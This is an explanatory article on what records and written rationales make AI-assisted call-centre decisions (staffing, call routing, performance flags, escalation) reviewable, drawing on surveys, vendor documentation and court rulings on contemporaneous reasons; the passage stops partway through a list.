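# Audit trails for AI-assisted operational decisions: what to record and what a reviewable rationale must contain

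## What is an AI-assisted operational decision, and what is an audit trail?

An operational decision is a recurring decision about how work is run: who works which shift, who gets which call or task, whose performance a manager looks into, and what gets escalated. It is AI-assisted when it draws on an AI output, meaning any score, forecast, ranking, classification, recommendation or text that an AI system produces. An audit trail is the linked set of records that lets another person reconstruct such a decision later.

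Most of these decisions are small. A large call centre makes thousands a day, many about a single call, and few deserve their own file. But some contribute to a warning, a lost bonus or a dismissal, and then the worker, an appeal manager, a regulator or a court may want to know how the result came about. By then the vendor may have updated the software and the supervisor may remember little, so anything that wasn't recorded is probably lost.

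### Four kinds of decision in a call centre

Call centres are a convenient example because they use software for nearly every part of managing work. In *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, Christl (2023) reviewed several thousand pages of documentation from Genesys, a leading vendor. By the company's own count, 4,000 customers used its cloud system to manage 720,000 workers. The documentation shows what employers can do with the software, but Christl concedes that it is much less clear how they set it up in practice.

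Staffing starts with a forecast of how many calls will come in. Planners multiply that number by the average handling time, roughly the average length of a call, to get the amount of work. If 100 calls arrive in half an hour and each takes 7.2 minutes, there are 720 minutes of work, enough to keep 24 people on the phone for the full 30 minutes. If each call takes 9.6 minutes, the same half-hour needs 32 people. Real plans add a margin because calls arrive unevenly. Scheduling software then turns the requirement into shifts and breaks. A planner typically sets the constraints beforehand and publishes or amends the rota afterwards, but may change very little. The effects on workers can be large. OPB's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026) is about LanguageLine Solutions, which is owned by the call-centre group Teleperformance and has Britain's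 National Health Service as a client.

Routing software assigns each call to a call handler. In its simpler form, it matches a waiting call with a free handler who has the right skills on file, such as a language or knowledge of a product. In predictive routing, as Christl describes it, the call centre picks one indicator to improve, such as average handling time. A machine-learning model built on past calls then scores every available handler for each call, and the handler with the highest score gets it. A balancing mechanism can override the ranking when lower-ranked handlers have been idle for too long. No person takes part in individual assignments, though people chose the indicator, entered the skills and set the idle-time limit, possibly months earlier.

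Performance flags draw on the same stream of data. The software logs when a handler receives, answers, holds, transfers and ends each call, and managers see the results as rankings, dashboards and alerts that pick out "outliers". Increasingly, the data also include the content of the calls. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) found that in British call centres, where supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, AI can now go through all of them. Its November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers found that 81.3% of those in telecoms and finance were under constant voice recording, which typically includes software that rates the sentiment of the conversation. *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports, citing the Guardian, that an OpenAI model assesses more than 50 aspects of each call at Co-op Legal Services,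 a British firm that advises on wills and probate, and passes the scores to managers. A supervisor normally decides how to respond to a flag, and may look into it, arrange coaching, start a disciplinary step or do nothing.

Escalation can apply to a call or to a worker's case. A call escalates when a chatbot hands it to a person or a handler passes it to a supervisor, and a poor sentiment score may prompt this. A worker's case escalates when a supervisor refers it to higher management, perhaps after a set number of flags. Either way, a person receives the call or case, but that person doesn't see the ones that weren't escalated. If a threshold prevented a case from being escalated, it may well be that nobody decided to hold it back.

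### Deciding, recommending, informing

A simple test of an AI output's role is what happens if nobody acts. If the output takes effect anyway, it determines the outcome. Predictive routing is a clear example because the caller is connected to a handler before anyone can object. In this case, the decider, meaning the person, body or automatic rule that settles the matter, is a rule.

An output is a recommendation when it proposes a particular action and a person decides whether to take it. For example, a planner decides whether to publish a draft rota, and a supervisor confirms or dismisses a flag. An override is a decision by that person to depart from the output.

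The AI's output may also be one piece of information among several. A supervisor preparing an annual review might consider a call score alongside customer complaints, attendance records and notes from a conversation with the call handler. The score doesn't include a recommendation, so the supervisor has to decide how much weight to give it.

The role an AI tool plays in a decision depends on how the employer uses it, so the product description is not enough to determine that role. *AI and Job Quality*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI, found that some employers used AI assessments of calls purely for coaching, while others fed them directly into performance evaluations. Workers who received the assessments as coaching could put them in context and act on what made sense, but that context was often missing from evaluations.

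One figure can also have several roles. A call centre may use average handling time to route calls and, in the same week, keep it in a supervisor's file as background. Union representatives from eight call centres told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment-related scores can move the variable part of pay by up to 40%. If a formula turns the score into a bonus, the output determines that part of the worker's income, even where a manager has the final say on everything else. Some of these call centres let workers ask a manager to review a badly scored call, but in others such a review is hard to get.

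Employers tend to describe their systems as support. The Co-op told the Guardian that its AI is solely a support tool and makes no decisions. That may well be accurate, and it would fit the general pattern. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, reviews research showing that most such systems outside platform work (delivery apps and the like) assist human decisions. The same review describes managers using algorithmic scores as a basis for sanction or termination, so a system described as support can still contribute to a dismissal. The legal distinctions between automated and assisted decisions do not match the three roles here.

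### How common these tools are

The best cross-country figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. They cover algorithmic management, which the OECD defines as software that fully or partly automates tasks traditionally done by human managers. This definition includes software that doesn't use AI, such as a program that enforces a fixed limit on call length using only arithmetic.

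The OECD working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The polling company Ipsos did the fieldwork between June and August 2024, and mid-level managers answered for workplaces of 20 or more people. The survey asked about software for 15 uses. A later OECD policy brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, lists four for instructing workers (such as allocating schedules and assigning clients), seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them. A firm counts as an adopter if it has software for at least one of these uses.

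By that measure, 90% of American firms are adopters, as are between 76% and 81% of firms in each of the four European countries and 40% in Japan. American and European firms differ more in how many tools they have. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, whereas European firms typically have three to five.

The widest gap between countries is in the use of software to sanction poor performance. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports from the working paper that 67% of American firms use it this way, compared with 4% in the four European countries and 1% in Japan. The brief gives only a combined figure of 14% for all six countries, which matches the average of these figures if each country counts equally ((67 + 4 × 4 + 1) / 6 = 14). Other uses follow the same pattern, with smaller gaps.

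| Share of firms with software to... | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| monitor the content or tone of calls, conversations or emails | 55% | 6% |
| track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |

The 67% figure counts firms that have such software. It doesn't count sanctions or show whether the software imposes them, proposes them or only supplies a number to a manager who was going to act anyway. American managers also reported adoption of about 90% for instruction, monitoring and evaluation alike. Those rates are suspiciously even, and managers who habitually answered yes to every question would produce similar figures, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. Stan says the OECD attributes the gap to regulation, but the OECD brief more cautiously lists regulation alongside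 the attitudes of firms and workers and the dialogue between them.

Surveys of other groups give lower figures than the OECD's. *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (Finunions, 2026) reports results from a survey of workers by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions. Software monitors the performance of 19% of EU workers, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the working hours of 10%. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October 2026 Eurobarometer poll of small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU companies, which found that 42% used AI or algorithmic management. These figures are consistent with the OECD's because a firm with one rota tool in one department counts as an adopter, even though most of its staff may never notice the tool.

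In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought the tools improved their decisions. But the problem they reported most often, at 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. Better records are relevant to both problems, though in different ways.

### The records of one flag

For example, a call handler's average call length rises from 7.2 minutes to 9.6, above her call centre's limit of 9.0. The software flags her, her supervisor confirms the flag, and she receives a warning. The figures don't show why her calls got longer. The software's flag is a recommendation, because she would not receive a warning unless her supervisor confirmed it.

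An event log is an automatic, time-stamped list of what a system did. For this flag it might contain the following entries, each with a date and a time to the second:

- the system computes the handler's average for the period, 9.6 minutes, against 7.2 for the period before
- the system compares 9.6 with the limit of 9.0 and creates a flag
- the flag appears on the supervisor's dashboard
- the supervisor opens the flag
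- the supervisor selects "confirm"

Call-centre software records most of this automatically. The last entry is harder to interpret. The supervisor may have confirmed that the figure was right, that the handler was at fault, or that a warning was the proper response, but the log uses the same word for all three judgements.

The difference would appear in the decision record, which holds the question, the material, the rule, the decider, the result, the reasons and the route of challenge for one decision. Here the question would be whether to warn this handler about the length of her calls. The material would be the two averages and anything else the supervisor consulted, such as recordings. The rule would be the limit of 9.0, along with any call centre policy on when exceeding it leads to a warning. The record would also include the supervisor's name, the warning, the supervisor's reasons,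 the person to whom the handler can appeal, and the deadline for appealing.

The reasons in that record are the rationale: those on which the decider relied, written when the decision was taken. A supervisor who had listened to some of the calls might write that the handler repeated questions customers had already answered, that this accounted for most of the extra time, and that earlier coaching on the same point had not helped. Someone else could check each of those statements. If the supervisor writes them down only when the appeal arrives, they may be perfectly honest, but they are then a recollection and a reviewer will give them less weight. (A reviewer is anyone who examines the decision afterwards, from an appeal manager to a court.)

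An explanation is an account of how the system arrived at its output. For this flag, the explanation is that the average was 9.6 and the limit was 9.0. That is complete and correct, but it isn't a reason to warn anybody. With a sentiment score or a predictive routing model, even an explanation is hard to get. Workers told Pannini and Benassi about drops in their scores that nobody could account for, and many managers seemed to have only a limited understanding of how the software calculated the scores. A good explanation would help those managers, but they would still have to give the worker a rationale.

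The audit trail joins these pieces and adds the change approvals, which record who authorised the settings and when. Someone chose the 9.0-minute limit, and if it had been 10.0 minutes the month before, the same calls would have raised no flag then. The log of the flag and the supervisor's reasons might not mention that change. Workers seem well aware that the software is only part of the matter. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, interviewed 34 telecoms call-centre workers in Britain and Greece, who tended to "see through" the technology to the organisational culture and business model behind it.

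A working audit trail lets a reviewer trace a warning letter to the decision record, then to the flag and the individual calls behind the average, and trace the limit to the manager who approved it. The records need something to connect them, such as a shared reference number. A call centre can record every call and still have no audit trail if the recordings are in one system, the warnings in another and the approval of the limit in somebody's email, with nothing to link them.

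The fidelity of the records, meaning whether they are true, is a separate question. If the decision record states that the supervisor listened to five calls, but the event log has no entry for anyone opening a recording, then either the log is incomplete or the supervisor did not listen. A reviewer with only one of the two records would have no reason to suspect either problem.

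## What should be recorded for staffing, routing, performance flags and escalation?

Records need to start well before a decision, because a warning about long calls may result from a setting that somebody changed weeks earlier. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out a method for deciding what to record, called reviewability. It comes from English administrative law, where courts mostly consider whether a public body made its decision properly, and seldom whether the outcome was right. Those using the method divide a system's life into four stages and work out, for each one, who may later have to account to whom and what records they would need.

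Commissioning covers everything that leads to the system being built. For predictive routing, the call centre would keep its reasons for buying the software, the indicator it chose to improve, its assessment of the likely effects on handlers, and the contract. Cobbe and colleagues want the buyer to be able to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. This is worth settling early because much of the next stage, model building, happens at the vendor. Records of that stage cover the data (which past calls, from which months), the proxies the developers chose and the test results. A fixed limit of 9.0 minutes involves no model, but someone still chose it, and a reviewer would want to know which calls it was based on.

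The decision-making stage produces most of the records. These cover the inputs, the outputs, what the supervisor saw on screen and did, and what followed. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from written procedure. A rule that supervisors must listen to five calls before confirming a flag is not evidence that any of them did. The last stage, investigation, covers audits and disclosures. Its records show who investigated what, what they found, what the employer disclosed and what it changed as a result.

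Recording everything would give reviewers too much to sift through and could expose a great deal about the people in the records. Cobbe and colleagues ask for information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will read it.

Their method leaves the format of the records open, as Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency*. Brandes considers an event log enough when inspection or the mechanical application of an agreed rule settles a matter, but calls for a decision record when people disagree, the evidence is incomplete, or somebody has to judge which rule applies. Comparing 9.6 with 9.0 is arithmetic, so a log entry is enough. Choosing 9.0 took judgement, as does deciding whether to warn the handler, so both need decision records.

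Standards may eventually help with the logs. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the enquiry stage. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* says the European draft has requirements for identifying the events to log through risk management, so the people who build and run the system would still choose much of what to log.

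### The fields

The same seven kinds of field recur in all four call-centre decisions, though their content differs.

| | Staffing | Routing | Performance flag | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their date | forecast of calls, average handling time, expected absence | call type, skills on file, handlers free at that moment | calls counted, period, mix of call types, outages | the words, score, request or flags that prompted it |
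| System and settings version | forecasting software, queueing formula | routing policy, indicator and its weight, AI routing on or off | formula for the average, calls left out | trigger rules, version of any scoring model |
| Output with uncertainty | people needed, with a range | handler chosen, with score | average, number of calls, spread | score, with known error rate |
| Threshold | target waiting time | minimum skill, idle-time limit | limit, who set it, since when | score or number of flags that moves a case up |
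| Options not taken | overtime, other rotas | other free handlers and their scores | coaching, no action; others over the limit | cases that stayed where they were |
| Human changes | edits to forecast or rota | transfers, edits to skills | flag confirmed, dismissed or corrected | referrals made or refused by a person |
| Result | actual calls, staff present, waiting times | length of call, transfer, repeat call | coaching, warning, loss of pay, appeal | who took the case, when, and how it ended |

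Settings are easy to overlook because they may stay the same for months and don't seem to belong to any one decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends recording the version in use, the settings that materially shape its behaviour, the approval and its scope. It excludes most low-level settings, and asks only for enough detail to identify when a change in configuration could plausibly account for a change in outcomes. The paper covers language models, but this limit works just as well for a routing weight.

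### Staffing: the date of an input

*Service times in call centers* (Gans, Liu and colleagues, 2010) describes planning as steps from forecast to rota, in which a queueing model converts the expected calls into the number of people needed. Each step uses the number from the one before, so an error in the forecast can reach the rota without being visible there.

Suppose a call centre expects 100 calls every half-hour and has a recorded average handling time of 6 minutes. That is 600 minutes of work, so it schedules 20 people. But the 6-minute figure dates from before the centre began taking billing disputes, and calls now average 7.2 minutes. The centre is four people short of the 24 it needs. Each half-hour leaves 120 minutes of work undone, or about 17 calls, and after two hours about 67 callers would be waiting if none hung up.

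Afterwards, the rota shows 20 people and the phone system shows long queues. A reviewer with only these facts might blame absence, slow handlers or a poor forecast of calls. The planning software's output doesn't identify the cause either, because 83 calls at 7.2 minutes each would also require 20 people. The stored input, "6.0 minutes, average for January to March", would reveal the mistake. If the software has since overwritten that figure with 7.2, the planner will appear to have miscalculated.

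Dated forecasts also let a reviewer judge staffing decisions by what the manager could have known at the time. In the model in *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* (2026), a manager sets base staffing before knowing how fast calls will arrive, then adds more expensive surge staff before each shift, when a better forecast is available. In practice the later forecast has errors too. A reviewer would need both forecasts, the time each was made, and the range each gave. If the forecast was 85 to 115 calls, then at 7.2 minutes per call the requirement ran from about 20 people to 28, and whoever chose 24 accepted the risk of having too few or too many.

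The record should identify the queueing formula used, because the formula has its own assumptions. Gans and colleagues studied 12 handlers at a bank whose speeds ranged from 3.86 to 6.33 calls an hour. A standard formula, which assumes all handlers are equally fast, predicted an average wait of 58.8 seconds with six of them on shift. The researchers then simulated the queue 100 times, each time with six handlers drawn at random from the 12. The wait was more than 20% longer than predicted in 18 trials and more than 20% shorter in 14. A record of only the number of people on shift is therefore incomplete, and a reviewer may also need to know who they were.

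Callers' behaviour can also violate the assumptions behind a staffing formula. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) studied the Missouri call centre where applicants for food benefits must complete an interview. The standard formula assumes that callers who hang up don't call back, but these callers had no alternative and rang again, so the congestion generated more calls. A planner using the formula would understaff the centre even with perfect data. Missouri's records did at least include a staffing option not taken. The department had estimated that it needed more than 400 people for calls alone, but it had 200 to 300 split among different tasks.

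### Routing: why her average rose

In the handling-time case, a reviewer needs the routing record to see why a handler's average rose from 7.2 minutes to 9.6. At her call centre, disputes take 12 minutes on average and other calls take 6. At first, 20% of her calls were disputes, so her average was 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2 minutes. Then the call centre changed its routing policy to send more disputes to experienced handlers. Disputes rose to 60% of her calls, which raised her average to 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.6 minutes, even though she took just as long over each kind of call as before.

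A genuine slowdown could have produced the same average.

| | Share of disputes | Minutes per dispute | Minutes per other call | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 12 | 6 | 7.2 |
| After, if only the routing changed | 60% | 12 | 6 | 9.6 |
| After, if she had slowed down by a third | 20% | 16 | 8 | 9.6 |

A handler working at normal speed will average more than 9.0 minutes if more than half of their calls are disputes. Keeping the old limit under the new policy was therefore bound to flag some handlers, however well they worked. The policy also makes their colleagues look faster. If the experienced group takes a quarter of all calls, and 60% of those are disputes, then disputes fall from 20% to under 7% of everyone else's calls, and their average time drops from 7.2 minutes to 6.4. On a ranking by speed, she would fall behind people who hadn't sped up at all.

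A call centre therefore has to link its routing and performance records. Each call's log entry needs the handler, the type of call, the routing policy in force and the duration, and the performance flag has to identify the calls used to calculate the average. A supervisor can then calculate what the average would have been with the old mix of calls and see that it is still 7.2. Without those records, the supervisor has only the average and the limit, both correct, and may well warn a handler who was flagged only because the mix of calls changed.

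Existing software supplies most of the raw material. AWS's *Data model for Connect Customer contact records* describes the logs of Amazon's call-centre service. Each record includes the queue, the handler's routing profile, times, holds and transfers. If disputes have their own queue, its name identifies the type of call. When nobody suitable is free, the software relaxes its skill requirements step by step and eventually offers the call to any handler in the queue. The record can show whether the handler was the intended match. AWS's *Contact data in the Connect Customer data lake* describes a table with more than 100 columns and a contact identifier that links it to other tables.

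These logs have gaps, however. If the routing criteria for a waiting call change more than three times, the record keeps only the last three versions. Once the number of actions on a contact passes a storage limit, later actions don't appear. The record is available for 24 months, which may be too short if a dispute starts late. An employer that wants a complete trail therefore has to export the record and supplement it.

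Routing policies need their own records. NICE's *AI Routing Agent Workload Report*, a page from another vendor's manual, gives the example of an administrator who wants shorter queues. She gives average handling time a low weight in the AI routing, waits a week and checks the report. She then raises the weight to medium-low and repeats the process until she is happy with the balance between waiting time and handlers' workload. This is a reasonable way to tune software, but every adjustment changes who gets which calls and could move a handler's average past a limit. The same software also switches AI routing on and off in short cycles to measure its benefit. Two calls an hour apart could therefore have reached a handler by different methods, so the log for each call should include whether AI routing was on.

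A routing log can store the scores of the handlers who were free but not chosen. An auditor could then check whether the software consistently passes over certain people, which a list of completed assignments can't show. Recorded skills also need a date, because handlers get better at the kinds of calls they receive, and those depend partly on earlier routing.

### Performance flags: what else could explain the number?

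Call type won't explain every difference between handlers. Gans and colleagues analysed logs from a bank's four American call centres and found that most of the variation in call length remained unexplained after they allowed for experience, congestion and how the call ended. They attributed this to the content of the calls. Some disputes are harder than others, and a routing policy may send the hardest ones to the best handlers. Comparing handlers by call type is much fairer than comparing raw averages, but it could still make a diligent handler look slow.

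The same study describes a real case similar to the handling-time example. One handler's average rose abruptly after an 18-day break. The researchers believed that the bank may have moved the handler to a different type of call, but they couldn't confirm this without personnel records or other information about the break. A supervisor with a dashboard is unlikely to do better than a team of statisticians with two and a half years of call logs. A flag should therefore include any recent change of team, duties or routing policy, as well as absences, training and system outages during the period.

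The record also needs the number of calls behind the average and the standard deviation of their length, which measures how widely they vary. Suppose she takes 40 calls a day and the standard deviation is 9 minutes. Chance alone would typically move a one-day average up or down by 9/√40, or about 1.4 minutes. Her average of 9.6 minutes is only 0.6 minutes above the limit, so it would mean very little if it came from one day's calls. Over 800 calls, roughly a month, the typical error shrinks to 0.3 minutes, and the same excess is harder to attribute to chance.

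Speed is also only part of performance. *Routing to Manage Resolution and Waiting Time in Call Centers*, a study using data from a financial firm, found that handlers taking the same type of call differed in both how long they took and how likely they were to resolve the problem. A handler who takes 14 minutes and resolves the problem may save the centre a second call. If the software records repeat calls, the flag should show them next to the average handling time.

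The most informative options not taken are often the other people the decision could have applied to. If five handlers exceeded 9.0 minutes and the supervisor dismissed four of the flags, the fifth handler could reasonably ask why theirs was not dismissed. The dismissed flags therefore need records too, each with a line on why the supervisor dismissed it. Whether that reason is good enough for review depends on its wording as well as its presence.

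### Escalation: cases that stayed put

A record of an escalation should identify what triggered it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, separated three triggers: the question was beyond the AI agent's abilities, an algorithm detected frustration or scepticism, or a human worker stepped in first. When the question was beyond the agent's abilities, ratings and repeat contacts were statistically indistinguishable from those in chats that people handled throughout. Ratings fell after the other two triggers, and fell more when the algorithm had detected frustration or scepticism. They also fell by 0.858 points in chats that never escalated. Recording only "escalated: yes" would have hidden the differences between triggers, and logging only escalated chats would have missed the drop in ratings among the rest.

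Escalation may depend on how callers talk as much as on what they need. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested AI assistants on simulated customers. In cases with an escalation route, the assistants handed over 3.8% of conversations with a neutral customer, but 31.2% (179 of 574) with one type of customer who kept talking after the decision. Of those 179 hand-offs, 152 counted as wrong endings. Persistent callers may therefore take up supervisors' time that quieter callers needed more. To detect this, a call centre has to record the facts of the case separately from what triggered the escalation.

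Cases that weren't escalated are the hardest to review, because nobody has looked at them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 calls are escalated and reviewers agree that 40 of those needed to be. Reviewers then take a random sample of 100 from the other 950 calls and find four that should have been escalated. This suggests about 38 missed calls in total, so the system caught only around half of the calls that needed escalation, even though 80% of its escalations were right. The estimate is rough, since with a sample this small anything from about 10 to 94 missed calls would be plausible. Making even a rough estimate requires a sample like this, which reviewers can draw only if the call centre keeps an entry for every call, escalated or not, with its score and the threshold at the time.

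Workers' cases need the same records because a dispute may be entirely about how one worker was treated compared with another. For example, a supervisor may refer one handler to higher management after three flags but only speak informally to another. The record should include the rule on when to refer, the supervisor's departures from it, and any request from the worker. Where workers can ask a manager to review a badly scored call, a refusal is a decision not to escalate and should be recorded with the name of the person who made it.

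Scores that infer emotion require extra care in both settings because they can be inaccurate, and the European Union also bans most emotion inference about workers. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) compared models' ratings of emotion in speech with experts' ratings, and the best model reached a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Results were far worse for subtle states such as concentration, which is presumably common among people who handle disputes. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026), a small pilot on real conversations, three programs labelled between 55% and 62% of 65 utterances correctly. But 38 of the 65 had the same label, so a program that always chose that label would have scored 58%.

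Human listeners aren't fully reliable judges of emotion either. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service conversations, examines how people's own reports of their emotions differ from other people's judgements. The record should therefore say "anger score 0.81, model version 4, threshold 0.75" and include the model's known error rate on similar calls. "Caller was angry" presents a weak inference as fact, and "handler was irritable" could end up as evidence in a disciplinary hearing. An employer may also have such scores without anyone having asked for them, because the sentiment setting in the Amazon service is on by default.

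### How much detail for which decision?

The level of detail depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do and how easily someone could undo it. A misrouted call wastes a few minutes, and a transfer fixes it. A routing policy affects every handler until somebody changes it. A lost shift is hard to restore after the week has passed.

| Decision | Record |
|---|---|
| routing of one call | event log entry |
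| routing policy, or a change to its settings | decision record |
| staffing requirement for one half-hour | event log entry with the inputs stored |
| published rota | decision record for the rota as a whole |
| late change to one person's shift | short decision record |
| performance flag, dismissed | short decision record |
| performance flag, confirmed | full decision record, with the calls behind it preserved |
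| escalation of a call, or none | event log entry with trigger, score and threshold |
| referral of a worker's case, or refusal | full decision record |

Storage is a minor obstacle. A call centre that handles 50,000 calls a day and keeps 2 kilobytes on each adds 100 megabytes a day, or about 37 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary phone. Recordings of the same calls, at 7.2 minutes each and the standard data rate for telephone audio, would take up about 63,000 gigabytes a year before compression. A large company could afford to store them, but they would form an enormous archive of private conversations. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping summaries and hashes (short digital fingerprints of a file) in the main trail, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access controls. For a confirmed flag, the call centre could then preserve the relevant recordings and leave the rest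 to its normal deletion schedule.

Staff time is the main limit on how many decisions can have written reasons. Writing reasons for 50,000 routed calls a day, at five minutes each, would take more than 4,000 hours, the daily work of about 520 people. Spending ten minutes on each of 40 flags a week would take less than seven hours. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of their organisations, 87% kept records automatically and 47% kept some by hand. Almost a quarter of participants said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. The participants came from an online platform and worked in many sectors, so the percentages are only a rough guide to call centres. Still, a supervisor who has to justify every trivial action will probably soon start pasting in the same sentence, which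 will make the few reasons that matter hard to pick out.

### Many trivial decisions, one person

Judging the harm of each decision separately can miss harm that builds up across many decisions. Sending one more dispute to an experienced handler is harmless, and by the rule above it merits only a line in a log. But if she takes 40 calls a day, the new policy raises her disputes from 8 to 24 and her time on the phone from 4.8 hours to 6.4. She has less time to recover between calls, and she also gets flagged. A reviewer could go through hundreds of these assignments without finding one that was wrong.

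Missouri's call centre is a much graver example. Applicants lost benefits because of how queues, staffing and repeat calls interacted, a problem Daw and colleagues call "emergent arbitrariness". There was no single faulty rule to remove. They contrast it with an earlier case, *Barry v. Lyon*, in which an automated match had imposed an unlawful extra requirement and the remedy was to remove that requirement. In Missouri, the telling evidence included totals. About half of all denials were procedural, such as for a missed interview, and callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. A federal judge found a due process violation.

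So a call centre needs totals for each person as well as entries for each call. Each month it could calculate each handler's share of disputes, time on calls, late shift changes, flags and refused referrals, and it could decide in advance when a total requires attention. For example, if somebody's share of disputes is more than double the centre's average, a manager would have to decide whether that should continue and write a decision record. The handler in the running example would be over that threshold, with 60% against an average of 20%. This fits Brandes's dividing line too, because each assignment follows mechanically from the policy, but whether one person should carry so much of its burden is an open question that somebody then has to answer.

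The data often exist already. NICE's report, for example, lists the percentage of a shift that each handler spends on active calls, next to the median for handlers with at least ten calls that day. An employer would mostly have to combine such figures and require someone to act on them.

A manager could use a monthly file on each worker's burdens to look for the slowest workers. Under Cobbe and colleagues' test of proportionality, the totals should therefore be few, and their stated purpose should be to check the system. The totals also miss any harm that nobody thought to count. If the routing software keeps sending the most abusive callers to the same patient handler, and no field records abuse, her totals will look normal. She would have to raise the problem herself, and the trail should then record her complaint and what the call centre did about it.

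## What must a rationale contain so that someone else can review it?

An appeal manager reading a supervisor's reasons is in much the same position as a court reviewing an official's decision. Neither was there at the time, so both have to work from what the decider wrote down. Courts have developed rules for this over many decades. The rules bind public bodies, so a private call centre can use them as a model but doesn't have to follow them.

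### Reasons given at the time

The American rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, had approved a utility company's reorganisation. But it made the company's managers give up the preferred shares they had bought while the plans were pending, at cost plus 4% interest. Other holders of such shares received stock in the new company. The SEC found no fraud. It relied on principles of fairness that it thought the courts had already established, but the Supreme Court held that those principles didn't extend to this case. The SEC also argued in court that its experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground, even if it was a good one, because the SEC hadn't based the order on it.

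Courts aren't this strict with everyone. An appeal court affirms a lower court's judgment if the result is correct, even if the reason was wrong. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds legislation on grounds that Congress never stated. The SEC was treated differently because Congress had entrusted it with a judgement, and a court that supplied a better reason would have been making that judgement itself. An appeal manager in a call centre may well have the power to substitute their own judgement, but that is a new decision and needs its own record.

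A U.S. agency may later elaborate on its original reasons for a decision, or it may decide afresh and give new ones, but it may not attach new reasons to the old decision. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), which concerned DACA, a programme that let some 700,000 people who had entered the country as children stay temporarily and apply to work. Elaine Duke, the department's acting head, ended the programme in September 2017 because she had concluded that it was unlawful. After a court found her explanation too thin, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memorandum, which added that the programme was at least legally questionable and that there were policy reasons to end it anyway. The Supreme Court disregarded both additions because they came nine months after the decision.

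The government called this a useless formality. The Court answered that people can respond properly only if the reasons stay put, and that reasons from the time of the decision are less likely to be convenient positions for a lawsuit. Justice Kavanaugh, in dissent, thought the rule should restrain only an agency's lawyers and not its officials, but the majority held that the timing was the problem, whoever was speaking. By the same logic, a reason that first appears at a call handler's appeal is suspect even if the supervisor supplies it personally. (A private employer whose reasons shift can also get into trouble in an employment dispute, though under different rules.)

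Duke's original reasons also had a gap. The legal defect she relied on concerned benefits such as permission to work, so it could justify ending those benefits, but she gave no reason why the department should also stop deferring deportations. Someone acting on a performance flag can easily leave a similar gap. An average above the limit justifies looking into a person's calls, but a warning needs a further reason.

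European Union institutions have a general duty to state reasons. In *Commission of the European Communities v Chambre syndicale nationale des entreprises* (1998), usually called *Sytraval*, the European Court of Justice required them to disclose their reasoning "in a clear and unequivocal fashion", so that the people concerned know the reasons and a court can review them. How much detail this takes depends on the decision. The institution needn't discuss every fact, and can leave out matters that are plainly secondary. The Court also distinguished missing or inadequate reasons, which are a procedural fault, from errors of substance, which are a separate ground for challenging the decision.

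*Staff Matters* (2026), the newsletter of the staff union Union Syndicale Bruxelles, describes a personnel decision that is the closest of these cases to a call centre. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, refused to move an employee up a grade. It never told him whether it considered his merits lower than or equal to those of the colleagues it did move up. If it considered them equal, it should have named the criterion it used to choose between them. A lower court accepted reasons that the agency supplied during the proceedings, partly because he could have guessed the likely reason for the refusal from a committee's opinion. In January 2026 the Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the refusal.

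Under that judgment, an institution must normally give its reasons with the decision. It can't supply missing reasons in court, and contradictory or unintelligible reasons count as missing. It can fix inadequate reasons only in exceptional cases, such as a recruitment competition with too many candidates to write to each one properly in time, and the person must still have a real chance to respond. The newsletter's commentator, a lawyer who represents EU staff, sees this strict duty as balancing the wide discretion that courts leave institutions over promotions. Supervisors also tend to have wide discretion over warnings.

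### Explanation and justification

The courts in these cases looked for reasons that could justify a decision. An account of how a score came about doesn't justify a decision, however detailed.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) separates four functions of an explanation and warns that supplying one of them doesn't supply the others. For the handling-time case they would look roughly like this:

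- factual: her average was 9.6 minutes and the limit was 9.0
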